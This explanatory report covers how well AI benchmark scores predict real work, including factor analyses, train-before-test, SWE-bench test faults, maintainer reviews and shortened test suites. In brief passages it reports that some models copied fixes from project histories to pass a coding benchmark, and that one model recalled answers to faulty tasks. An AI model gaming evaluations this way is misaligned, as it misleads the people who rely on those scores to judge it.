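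Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark. The average rank correlation between pairs of groups was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the groups' shared variance. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor (R² 0.474), so Kearns regards it as a stand-in for size. But size can be only part of the explanation for the correlations, because their average was still 0.48 after he removed the predicted effect of size from every score.

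Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several separate abilities. His analysis produced three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, instead of the dominant general factor. He credits this to separating size from ability, but a version that left size out gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Both versions rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the ceiling at 100%. The three factors therefore seem to result more from the rescaling than from the treatment of size.

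He also tested how well the abilities predict scores on a group of puzzles left out of the analysis. For each group, he fitted the prediction on the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the top 20%, which is similar to the problem a buyer faces when stronger models appear. Both methods that use past scores predicted much better than model size alone. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for an older one, and 3.56 for size. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single group of puzzles.

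Developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't publish how large those models are, so *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. Its data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which runs every model through the same harness. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had 421 configurations with enough scores to include, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons. Only 96 of them had scores on all twelve tests. Among those 96, every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first of three extracted factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance.

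*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the total variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. Those scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the result is not independent confirmation.

The first factor in Zhu's data correlated with release date (R² = 0.505), so a leaderboard that mixes old and new models partly ranks them by age. Removing the date trend from every score lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of this drop is very uncertain (the interval runs from −5 to 33 points). The adjustment also removes real improvement in newer models, along with any other effect of date. But the adjusted figure is more relevant to a buyer choosing among models released in the same few months.

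### Whether tests of paid work add anything

Four of the twelve tests imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' answers on professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, models complete tasks on the command line, and in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, they use software tools to serve simulated customers. Zhu checked in two ways whether these tests measure something the average score doesn't reflect.

Zhu first checked whether the work tests formed a separate factor. After removing the date trend, Zhu kept only factors larger than those that random data of the same shape would produce. Only one factor passed, so the work tests did not form a separate one. The same rule had also given one factor before the adjustment, when the second factor's strength was 0.91, below the 1.57 it had to exceed.

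Zhu also extracted three factors from the adjusted scores, although the rule didn't support three. All four work tests then loaded most heavily on the same factor, at 0.50 to 1.01. But even this factor isn't specific to paid work, because AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loaded on it at 0.69, more than either customer-service test did.

As a second check, Zhu predicted each model's score on each work test from its scores on the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors extracted from them. The predictions were always for models left out of the fitting. The three factors predicted slightly better than the average, lowering the squared error by 0.037 squared standard deviations (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and raising the share of variance predicted from 77% to 81%.

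This improvement is very small for a buyer. Those shares correspond to correlations of about 0.88 and 0.90. By the gain formula, with 20 candidates whose target results have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer's expected gain would rise from 8.2 to 8.4 points.

The advantage also depended on Zhu's prediction method. It appeared with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With two decision-tree methods, which sort models into groups by whether their scores pass certain thresholds, three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result deserves more trust because the tree methods predicted less accurately to begin with and 96 models are few for such methods, but it would still be unwise to base a buying policy on it.

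The evidence supports Zhu's conclusion that the twelve tests contain some structure that a single index misses, but it doesn't show that the four work tests in particular contain extra information. The same linear method also improved predictions of the eight other tests, by an average of 0.048. Zhu hid only one work test at a time, so the other three stayed among the predictors. Finding out whether academic tests could replace work tests would require hiding all four together. The study measured how well the tests predict one another, but it had no outcome from outside the leaderboard, so it doesn't show how well any of them predicts real work.

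*AGC-Bench* (2026) makes a stronger claim that creativity is a separate ability. It found a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six areas of creative work. After the researchers removed the part of the scores that a measure of reasoning could predict, a single factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance, though little variance may have remained. The creative tests still agree with one another, but this might be because better models have some other advantage that the reasoning measure didn't capture.

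### Commonsense tests and the tasks they should predict

A more direct check is to test whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. Gevers and Daelemans did this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and a revised version of each. Two revisions filtered out faulty questions and two reworded the questions. They then tested the models on eight other tasks that require working out what a text leaves unsaid.

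To separate common sense from general ability, they controlled for model size and for scores on three other tests, which cover grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic. The last column of the table gives the results of their family hold-out. An R² below zero means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Questions | Predicting accuracy for an unseen family |
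|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | About 192 | R² 0.48 |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | About 100 | R² 0.45 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | About 201 | R² 0.24 |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | Some improvement |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | About 121 | Improvement only on another measure, macro F1 |
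| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | About 64 | Improvement only on macro F1 |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark uses | About 100 | R² below zero |
| CEI | How a speaker feels | 31 | R² below zero |

The commonsense scores made a large difference for False Beliefs, where size and the three control tests alone gave an R² of about −0.28. For TRIP, they raised R² from about 0.04. Both final figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of several versions of the prediction. For most of the other tasks, a buyer would have learned little from the commonsense scores, and on Implicature some higher-scoring models did worse.

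Some of the failures may come from small samples. CEI has 31 questions, so at an accuracy near 50%, luck alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as about 0.4. CEI is therefore weak evidence against the benchmarks. SARC7 and Implicature are larger, so small samples are a less convincing explanation for the failures on those tasks.

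The benchmarks did poorly at picking the best model. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the 23 models were ordered randomly. The overlap between the two top threes, measured as the number of models in both divided by the number in either, averaged at most 0.25, or about one shared model out of three. The overlap expected by chance was 0.08.

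A benchmark's subject did not help in deciding which one to use. Over all the pairs, benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks in their own area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks in other areas. The revised benchmarks also did not consistently predict better than the originals. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, but its reworded version had a correlation of only 0.35.

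All these results come from multiple-choice questions, where Gevers and Daelemans counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Models might rank differently when they write out their answers, which is how most customers would use them.

### How unequal practice changes the order

A model's score on a test depends partly on how much its training included tasks of that kind. One developer may have added thousands of school mathematics problems to the training data, while another added none. Such training can raise the score even if the model never saw the test's actual questions, just as a student who has sat many practice papers does better on an exam with new questions.

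In an invented example, full practice on a kind of task adds 15 points to a model's score. Model A has had full practice for test 1 and none for test 2. Model B would score 5 points higher than Model A if neither had practiced, and it has had a third of the full practice for each test.

| | Test 1, as released | Test 2, as released | Either test, after full practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 60 | 75 |
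| Model B | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The tests rank the two models differently, although the models differ in only one underlying ability. The rankings match once both models have had full practice.

Zhang and colleagues, who had found contradictory rankings among existing language model tests, tried this remedy on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. Their method, *train-before-test*, has four steps:

1. Take a benchmark that comes with separate training questions.
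2. Fine-tune every model on the same training questions.
3. Try three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model, and keep the version that does best on a set of validation questions.
4. Measure that version on the test questions.

Fine-tuning each of the 61 models separately for each of the 24 benchmarks produced 1,464 models. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings from two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before this training to 0.76 after it. This means that, on average, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest outlier was NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

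Before the training, choosing a benchmark from the right subject didn't guarantee agreement either. The two mathematics benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.55, which rose to 0.84 after training. Training also strengthened the general factor. The main component's share of the variance in scores rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. Some of the separate "abilities" that researchers find in ordinary scores may therefore be differences in how much the models have practiced.

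There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Much of the agreement may come from pairs of models that are easy to rank, because the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest and the main component rose with training compute. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Even benchmarks that agree with each other may all fail to measure what the buyer cares about.

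One of their results makes it less likely that the fine-tuning itself created the agreement. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict, on documents from 2025 newer than any of the models. For *base models*, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, perplexity before any fine-tuning had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after it. For models already trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.51, so perplexity is a doubtful way to choose a finished chatbot.

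Train-before-test needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for separate training questions by using a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. This method brought the rankings from the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together and preserved the order on two benchmarks that already agreed.

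A firm that will use a model as released should still take practice into account. If the firm's task resembles test 1 in the invented example, model A is 5 points better for it. Train-before-test would pick model B, which is the right choice only if the firm first trains the model on its own examples.

### How to weight general and task-specific scores

The firm can treat the average of many tests (the general index) and a test close to its job (the task test) as two predictors of the same target. It should first put both in standard deviations from their averages, or the one with the wider spread will count for more. If the relations are straight lines, the best weights are in proportion to

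- for the general index: r_GT − r_ST × r_GS
- for the task test: r_ST − r_GT × r_GS

where r_GT is the correlation between the index and the target, r_ST is the correlation between the task test and the target, and r_GS is the correlation between the index and the task test.

The product r_GT × r_GS is the correlation the task test would have with the target if it predicted the target only through what it shares with the index. The task test should get weight only to the extent that its actual correlation with the target exceeds this product. This is the same idea as incremental validity, but it also gives the weights.

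In the next table, the index correlates at 0.7 with the target and at 0.8 with the task test, which is close to the average correlation between tests in Zhu's data.

| Correlation of task test with target | Best weights, index : task test | Correlation with target, best weights | Correlation with target, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 100 : 0 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 85 : 15 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
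| 0.70 | 50 : 50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 20 : 80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.875 | 0 : 100 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Here, a task test with a correlation of 0.56 adds nothing to the index, and one with a correlation of 0.875 makes the index unnecessary. Between these two values, equal weights are never more than about 0.05 worse than the best weights, and a firm can rarely estimate the correlations well enough to do better.

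A reasonable rule is to start with half the weight on the general index and half on one or two task tests, and to change the split only on evidence from the target. The firm should choose task tests that give the model the same kind of work as the job, in the same form, because tests with the right subject in their names did badly both in Gevers and Daelemans's study and in the rankings made before train-before-test was applied. If a task test matches the job only in subject and no evidence supports using it, the index alone is safer.

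Some task tests deserve more than half the weight. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 (interval 0.50 to 0.92) with their ranking on real changes. It put 89% of pairs of models in the right order, a higher share than either of two common alternative rankings. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73, so the exact figure is unreliable. A firm that wants such predictions still has good reason to favour this test.

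The case for a test based on a strategy game is weaker. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) reports that scores on predicting events in the game have correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with leaderboards for forecasting real events, higher than the 0.76 correlation between game scores and a general index. But each leaderboard shared only four to six models with the test, and even with six, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.98. The comparison also omits how well the general index predicts the same leaderboards, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Half the weight is enough for the game-based test until someone measures that on more models.

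The weights should also change as the choice narrows. Once the firm has used the general index to remove the weak models, range restriction makes the index much less useful for comparing the finalists. The firm should then rely mostly on the task test or, better, on a trial. If it plans to fine-tune, it should give each finalist the same training on a sample of the firm's own examples before comparing them.

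## Checking benchmark scores against results at work

Few studies have compared models' test scores with the results of real work. Most of them concern software, because programmers already judge each other's work. Somebody proposes a change to a program, called a *patch*, and a *maintainer* of the project either *merges* (accepts) it or asks for revisions. The best-known test in the field, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 past problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the old code and a description of the problem, and its patch only has to pass hidden automated tests, whereas a maintainer considers much more than test results.

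### Patches that pass the tests but aren't ready to merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared benchmark scores with results at work. For *Research Update* (2025), it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge.

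Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the result is weaker evidence about test-passing patches than it sounds. Even if half of all such patches were good enough, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four were. The staff estimated that those four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original developers had spent on the tasks.

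The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is much stronger. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed patch.) Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR allowed for their strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% therefore gets 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests. The maintainers judged that roughly half of the test-passing patches weren't good enough to merge.

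A buyer who expects a model that scores 60% to fix 60% of their problems will therefore probably be disappointed. But the models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

The study says less about the order of the models. The table shows how many patches passed the tests, out of about 95 per model. It also shows METR's estimate, under each kind of grading, of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. (Task length is how long the task takes a person.)

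| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length, graded by tests | Task length, graded by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Someone choosing from all five models by test results would have picked Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also came first in the maintainers' grading. Without that model, they would have picked GPT-5, which tied for last there. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

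These task lengths are noisy, as METR warns, and five models are too few to validate a ranking. Even a correlation of 0.9 over five models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99 by Fisher's method.

### A trial with experienced developers

METR also ran a randomised trial in 2025 to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers. METR's Becker (2025) recounts in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that the developers took longer when they had access to AI. At the time, the best models could fix 40–52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer can easily spend the time a patch saved on checking and repairing it.

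The trial compared working with AI to working without it, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to buy an AI tool at all, but not for choosing between models. To compare models, the researchers would have had to assign different ones at random. The trial also tested tools from early 2025, so its result is a poor guide to how much time a current model would save or waste.

### Faulty tasks and the order of models

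The test results can also be wrong about whether code works. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

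OpenAI picked problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. If all the other problems are sound, 82 of the 500 are faulty, or about 16%. That is still more than the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. The audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

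The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it probably caught tests that reject good patches more reliably than tests that accept bad ones. One person's audit of 100 random tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, used Claude and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature.

Faulty tasks don't necessarily change how models rank. In an invented benchmark, a fifth of the tasks have tests that no model can pass without knowing the expected answer.

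| | Sound tasks (80%) | Faulty tasks (20%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 64% |
| Model B | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Model B, if it saw half of the faulty tasks' answers in training | 75% | 50% | 70% |

In the first two rows, both scores are too low, but the better model still wins. The faults reverse the order only when they affect the models differently, as in the last row. OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model correctly recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Models may also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some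 models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

Lenient tests can also change the ranking if they help some systems more than others. When *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and corrected errors in how the software read the results, Amazon's coding agent lost seven passes and a rival, devlo, lost three. This turned Amazon's lead of 55% to 54.2% into a tie at 53.6%, and 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries changed rank. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stricter tests, which rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed. The rank correlation fell to 0.82, compared with 0.98 under UTBoost's tests, and the leading agent dropped to fifth.

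These changes look less dramatic given how close the leaders were. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified task by task. None of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries differed significantly. The top two each solved 396 problems, including 378 that both solved and 18 that the other missed. In a typical adjacent pair, only one entry solved 61 of the problems, counting both entries' solutions, and their totals differed by one. By the formula for labelled disagreements in the section on unlabelled data, confirming a gap that small would take about 240,000 problems.

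The benchmark can still separate entries that are further apart. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after correction for the number of comparisons. A buyer can use the benchmark to rule out weaker systems, but should treat the leaders as tied and choose among them on other evidence.

### The harness as part of the shift

Each entry on that leaderboard combines a model with a *scaffold*, the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points, so changing the scaffold can change a model's score by far more than the gap between two leading entries.

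A buyer also can't correct for the scaffold by adding a fixed number of points. Liu and colleagues found two scaffolds, one that did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one that did better with GPT-4o. These comparisons aren't controlled experiments, since different teams built the entries at different times and some worked harder on them. One team submitted the same model and scaffold three times and scored 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. Some of the difference between scaffolds may therefore come from how much work went into them.

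The first section gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the game test ARC-AGI-3, and which one to use depends on the buyer's question. The 62.7% from the plain harness is right for comparing Astra with other models under equal conditions. The 99.9% matters more to a firm that will use the memory features OpenAI designed for the other harness. To compare Astra with a rival on that basis, the firm would need the rival's score with the rival's best software. Neither figure is enough for a firm that will run the model in its own software.

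Anyone who sets up a harness can check it by first reproducing a published score. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4. A large mismatch would suggest a fault in the setup, which might otherwise be mistaken for a weakness of the model.

### Occupations and open-ended research

Outside software, the closest thing to a validation study compares a cheap test with a more realistic one, OpenAI's GDPval, whose professional tasks come from 44 occupations. For *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 requests for each of 43 of those occupations, and used a language model to judge ten models' answers. They estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

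The ten models' scores on the cheap tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with their GDPval scores for the same occupation. The cheap tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant.

Ten models are enough to suggest a link but not to measure it precisely. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 over ten models has an approximate 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations adds less precision than it might seem to, because the same ten models appear in all of them. Zhu points out that Wan and colleagues also compared benchmarks one at a time. Their study therefore doesn't show that a test for the right occupation predicts better than an average of many general tests. GDPval is also a test, so a model that does well on it may still disappoint an employer.

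These tests may be useful more because they use realistic written requests than because they match the buyer's exact profession. Wan and colleagues also built tests for 143 narrower work activities from real requests to chatbots, and these mostly ranked the models in a similar order. The model gpt-oss-120b came first in 35 of the 37 tests that had a clear winner.

Research is harder to grade because nobody can write an automated test for a good finding. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers gave its versions overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had tested its ideas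 on small or artificial datasets, and when other AI tools reviewed its work and found weaknesses, it mostly added caveats instead of changing its approach.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agent's own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. The study is good evidence that an agent can be strong at engineering and still fall well short of publishable research. It can't validate a ranking, because the only other model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted just one of the two questions, used a different scaffold, and failed in much the same ways.

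### A small pilot for a buyer

A software firm with two finalists can check them on its own work:

1. Choose about 40 recent tasks from private code, so that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Include tasks that have no automated tests, since benchmarks leave these out.
2. Run each model in the harness the staff will use, with the same budget, and don't change either system during the pilot.
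3. Have programmers review the patches blind, mixed with about 20 patches by colleagues that the firm has already accepted, to show how strict the reviewers are. Reviewers shouldn't get patches they might recognise.
4. Allow one round of corrections if staff would do so in practice. Record whether the reviewer accepts the final patch and how many minutes of staff time it took.
5. Decide beforehand how to weigh accepted patches against staff time and price.

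Suppose the reviewers would accept 45% of model A's patches and 30% of model B's in the long run. On 25% of tasks they would accept only A's patch, and on 10% only B's. With 42 tasks, A has about a 95% chance of having more patches accepted than B. The firm would need about 120 tasks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but it doesn't need significance if it only wants to pick the better model. If the two models' results are nearly equal, it can choose the cheaper one.

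The pilot is less useful for checking whether a model meets a pass mark, because with 42 tasks the margin of error on A's 45% is about 15 points either way. If the firm is also unsure whether to use AI at all, it should set aside more tasks and randomly choose which ones staff do with the winning model and which they do without AI. It can then compare total staff time, including reviews and repairs, to see whether the model saves time.

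## Choosing and shortening an evaluation suite

A firm that regularly buys or trains models will want to run the same set of tests on each new one. The best reason to pick a test is that its scores have matched models' results on the job. Few people have that evidence, so tests are usually judged by other test scores. People ask whether the differences between models' scores are larger than the test's noise, whether the test ranks small models the same way it ranks large ones, and whether it agrees with established tests.

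### Spread and noise

A test is of little use if models' scores on it differ by less than they fluctuate. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measure both in *Signal and Noise*. *Signal* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing. *Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few versions saved in training. They divide each by the average score, which roughly cancels out in the ratio of signal to noise.

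Suppose models score between 40% and 44% on test X, with noise of 0.2 points, and between 30% and 42% on test Y, with noise of 1.5 points. The ratio of score range to noise is 20 for X and 8 for Y, so X is the better test by this criterion even though its scores are closer together.

Heineman and colleagues checked the ratio against a common decision. A developer trains small models on several collections of text, then uses the collection that gives the best scores to train a large model. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of collections that rank in the same order for small and large models. Across a set of multiple-choice tests, neither signal nor noise alone was correlated with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79. The researchers chose the measure of spread that gave the highest correlation from about 20, so 0.79 is probably slightly too high, although many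 of the other measures gave similar results.

Developers can also improve the signal-to-noise ratio of an existing test. Averaging the scores of several saved versions of a model reduces noise, and so does dropping the noisiest parts of the test. Some subsets with fewer than half the questions led to more reliable decisions than the full test.

A good signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show what a test measures. For example, counting the words in each model's answers would separate models very clearly, with hardly any noise.

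### Rankings of small models that hold for large ones

The small and large models in that study came from *DataDecide*. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 text collections and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They ranked the collections by the average score of the 150-million-parameter models on ten tests. This ranking put about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections in the same order as the billion-parameter models did, a Kendall correlation of about 0.6.

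The tests differed greatly in how much computing they needed to give useful rankings. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent rankings with 100,000 times less computing than the large models needed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely informative until the researchers used partly trained versions of the large models. Some tests gave no useful ranking below a certain model size, then improved steadily above it. A developer who picks tests based on results from large models may therefore find them useless for small experiments.

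Scoring a test by the probability a model assigns to the right answer can reveal differences that accuracy misses. Suppose a small model assigns the right answer to a question a probability of 28% after training on collection A and 33% after training on collection B, but assigns one wrong answer 35% in both cases. Both versions get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same, even though the version trained on B is closer to the right answer. With measures of this kind, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which collection would produce the better large model for more than 80% of pairs on five well-known tests, using 0.01% of the computing used for the large models.

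On half of the ten multiple-choice tests, small models also gave better predictions when scored by the total probability of all the listed answers, including the wrong ones. That total can hardly measure knowledge, but it may reflect the model's familiarity with that kind of text, which happens to correlate with later success. A developer can use it to compare text collections, but it would be a poor training target.

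Both studies used the same 25 collections, and the largest models in this comparison had a billion parameters, which is small for a language model today. The studies also tried to predict the large models' scores on the same test, so a test can rank small models in the same order as large ones and still be irrelevant to the job.

### Why agreement can preserve an old error

People often recommend a new test because it ranks models in the same order as a respected one. This agreement is good evidence for the new test if the respected test has been checked against the target and the new test is only meant to be cheaper. Otherwise, relying on agreement can lead people to prefer a test with the same fault as the respected one.

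Suppose an old test rewards both ability, which the firm cares about, and long answers, which it doesn't. Let ability and answer length be unrelated across models, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let

old test = ability + 0.75 × length.

The firm is considering two replacements for the old test. One is a shorter version that uses the same formula plus noise (standard deviation 0.4). The other ignores length but has the same amount of noise.

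| Test | Correlation with old test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shorter version | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Test that ignores length | 0.74 | 0.93 |

If the firm chose by agreement with the old test, it would take the shorter version. By the gain formula, with 20 candidates whose target results have a standard deviation of 5 points, that choice would lower the top scorer's expected gain from 8.7 to 7.1 points. Even a perfect measure of ability would correlate at only 0.8 with the old test.

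*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that a compact test called MixEval has a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena. That makes MixEval a good substitute for predicting Arena votes. But if voters are swayed by something a buyer doesn't care about, MixEval may reward it too.

Low agreement doesn't show that a new test is better either, since a test with many wrong answers in its key would also disagree with other tests. The revised commonsense benchmarks didn't consistently predict other tasks better than the originals did, which is a reason not to trust repairs too quickly. It is more useful to find pairs of models that the old and new tests rank in opposite orders, and try those models on the actual work.

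### Estimating a score from fewer questions

Running a full suite can be expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's score from a small part of each test. The best-known attempt, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) by Maia Polo and colleagues, used 100 chosen questions to estimate scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, to within about 2 points. If 2 points is the average error and the model's accuracy is 70%, a simple random sample would need about 330 questions to do as well.

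The method borrows *item response theory* from educational testing. It has four steps:

1. Collect older models' answers to every question. From these, estimate each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.
2. Group similar questions and pick one from each group.
3. Give a new model only the chosen questions, and estimate its ability from its answers.
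4. Predict its answers to the rest, and combine this prediction with a weighted average of its results on the chosen questions.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested whether such methods work because they choose questions carefully. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. They treated three quarters of the models as the older ones, and each method could use only 50 answers from each remaining model.

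Averaging results on 50 random questions gave a typical error of 4.8 points, and the tinyBenchmarks method gave 3.3. A very simple method lowered the error to 2.9 by fitting a regression on the older models to predict the full score from results on 50 random questions. Searching through 10,000 random sets for the best one lowered it only to 2.7, so most of the benefit came from the regression and very little from choosing the questions.

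In Zhang and colleagues' averages, a plain random sample of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50. This contradicts their conclusion, also in the paper, that a plain sample with twice as many questions beats every method. The plain sample did win with four times as many questions.

Some elaborate methods for shortening a test are less accurate than choosing questions at random. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random samples of various sizes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had an average error of 3.9 points. The average error was 3.3 points for tinyBenchmarks and 18.7 for one version of a method called SparseEval.

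### When new models are better than old ones

People mostly test new models, which are often better than any used to fit the predictor. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues fitted each method on the weakest half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. The plain random sample was about as accurate as before, with an error of 4.6 points, but the error of the random sample with regression rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points. Using more questions barely helped the regression method. With 200 questions, its error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain sample.

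Regression to the mean is one reason. Suppose the older models' true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck in a 50-question sample adds noise of about 7 points. A well-fitted regression then moves every result about a third of the way back towards 40%. This is right for another model from the same pool, but if a new model's true score is 75% and it gets 75% of the sample right, the regression would estimate its score at about 64%.

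In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found the same problem with a newer method of their own, mRMR++. It picks questions that are informative about the full score without repeating one another, then fits a regression that can also use pairs of answers. They used 30 older models and a tenth of the questions from seven benchmarks. The middle columns of the table give average errors in points, and the last two are calculated from the paper's Kendall correlations.

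| Method | Error, similar models | Error, better models | Pairs in right order, similar models | Pairs in right order, better models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.5 | 10.5 | 92% | 76% |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 1.9 | 3.7 | 90% | 87% |
| Plain random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 88% | 88% |
| Random sample with correction | 2.4 | 2.9 | 88% | 88% |

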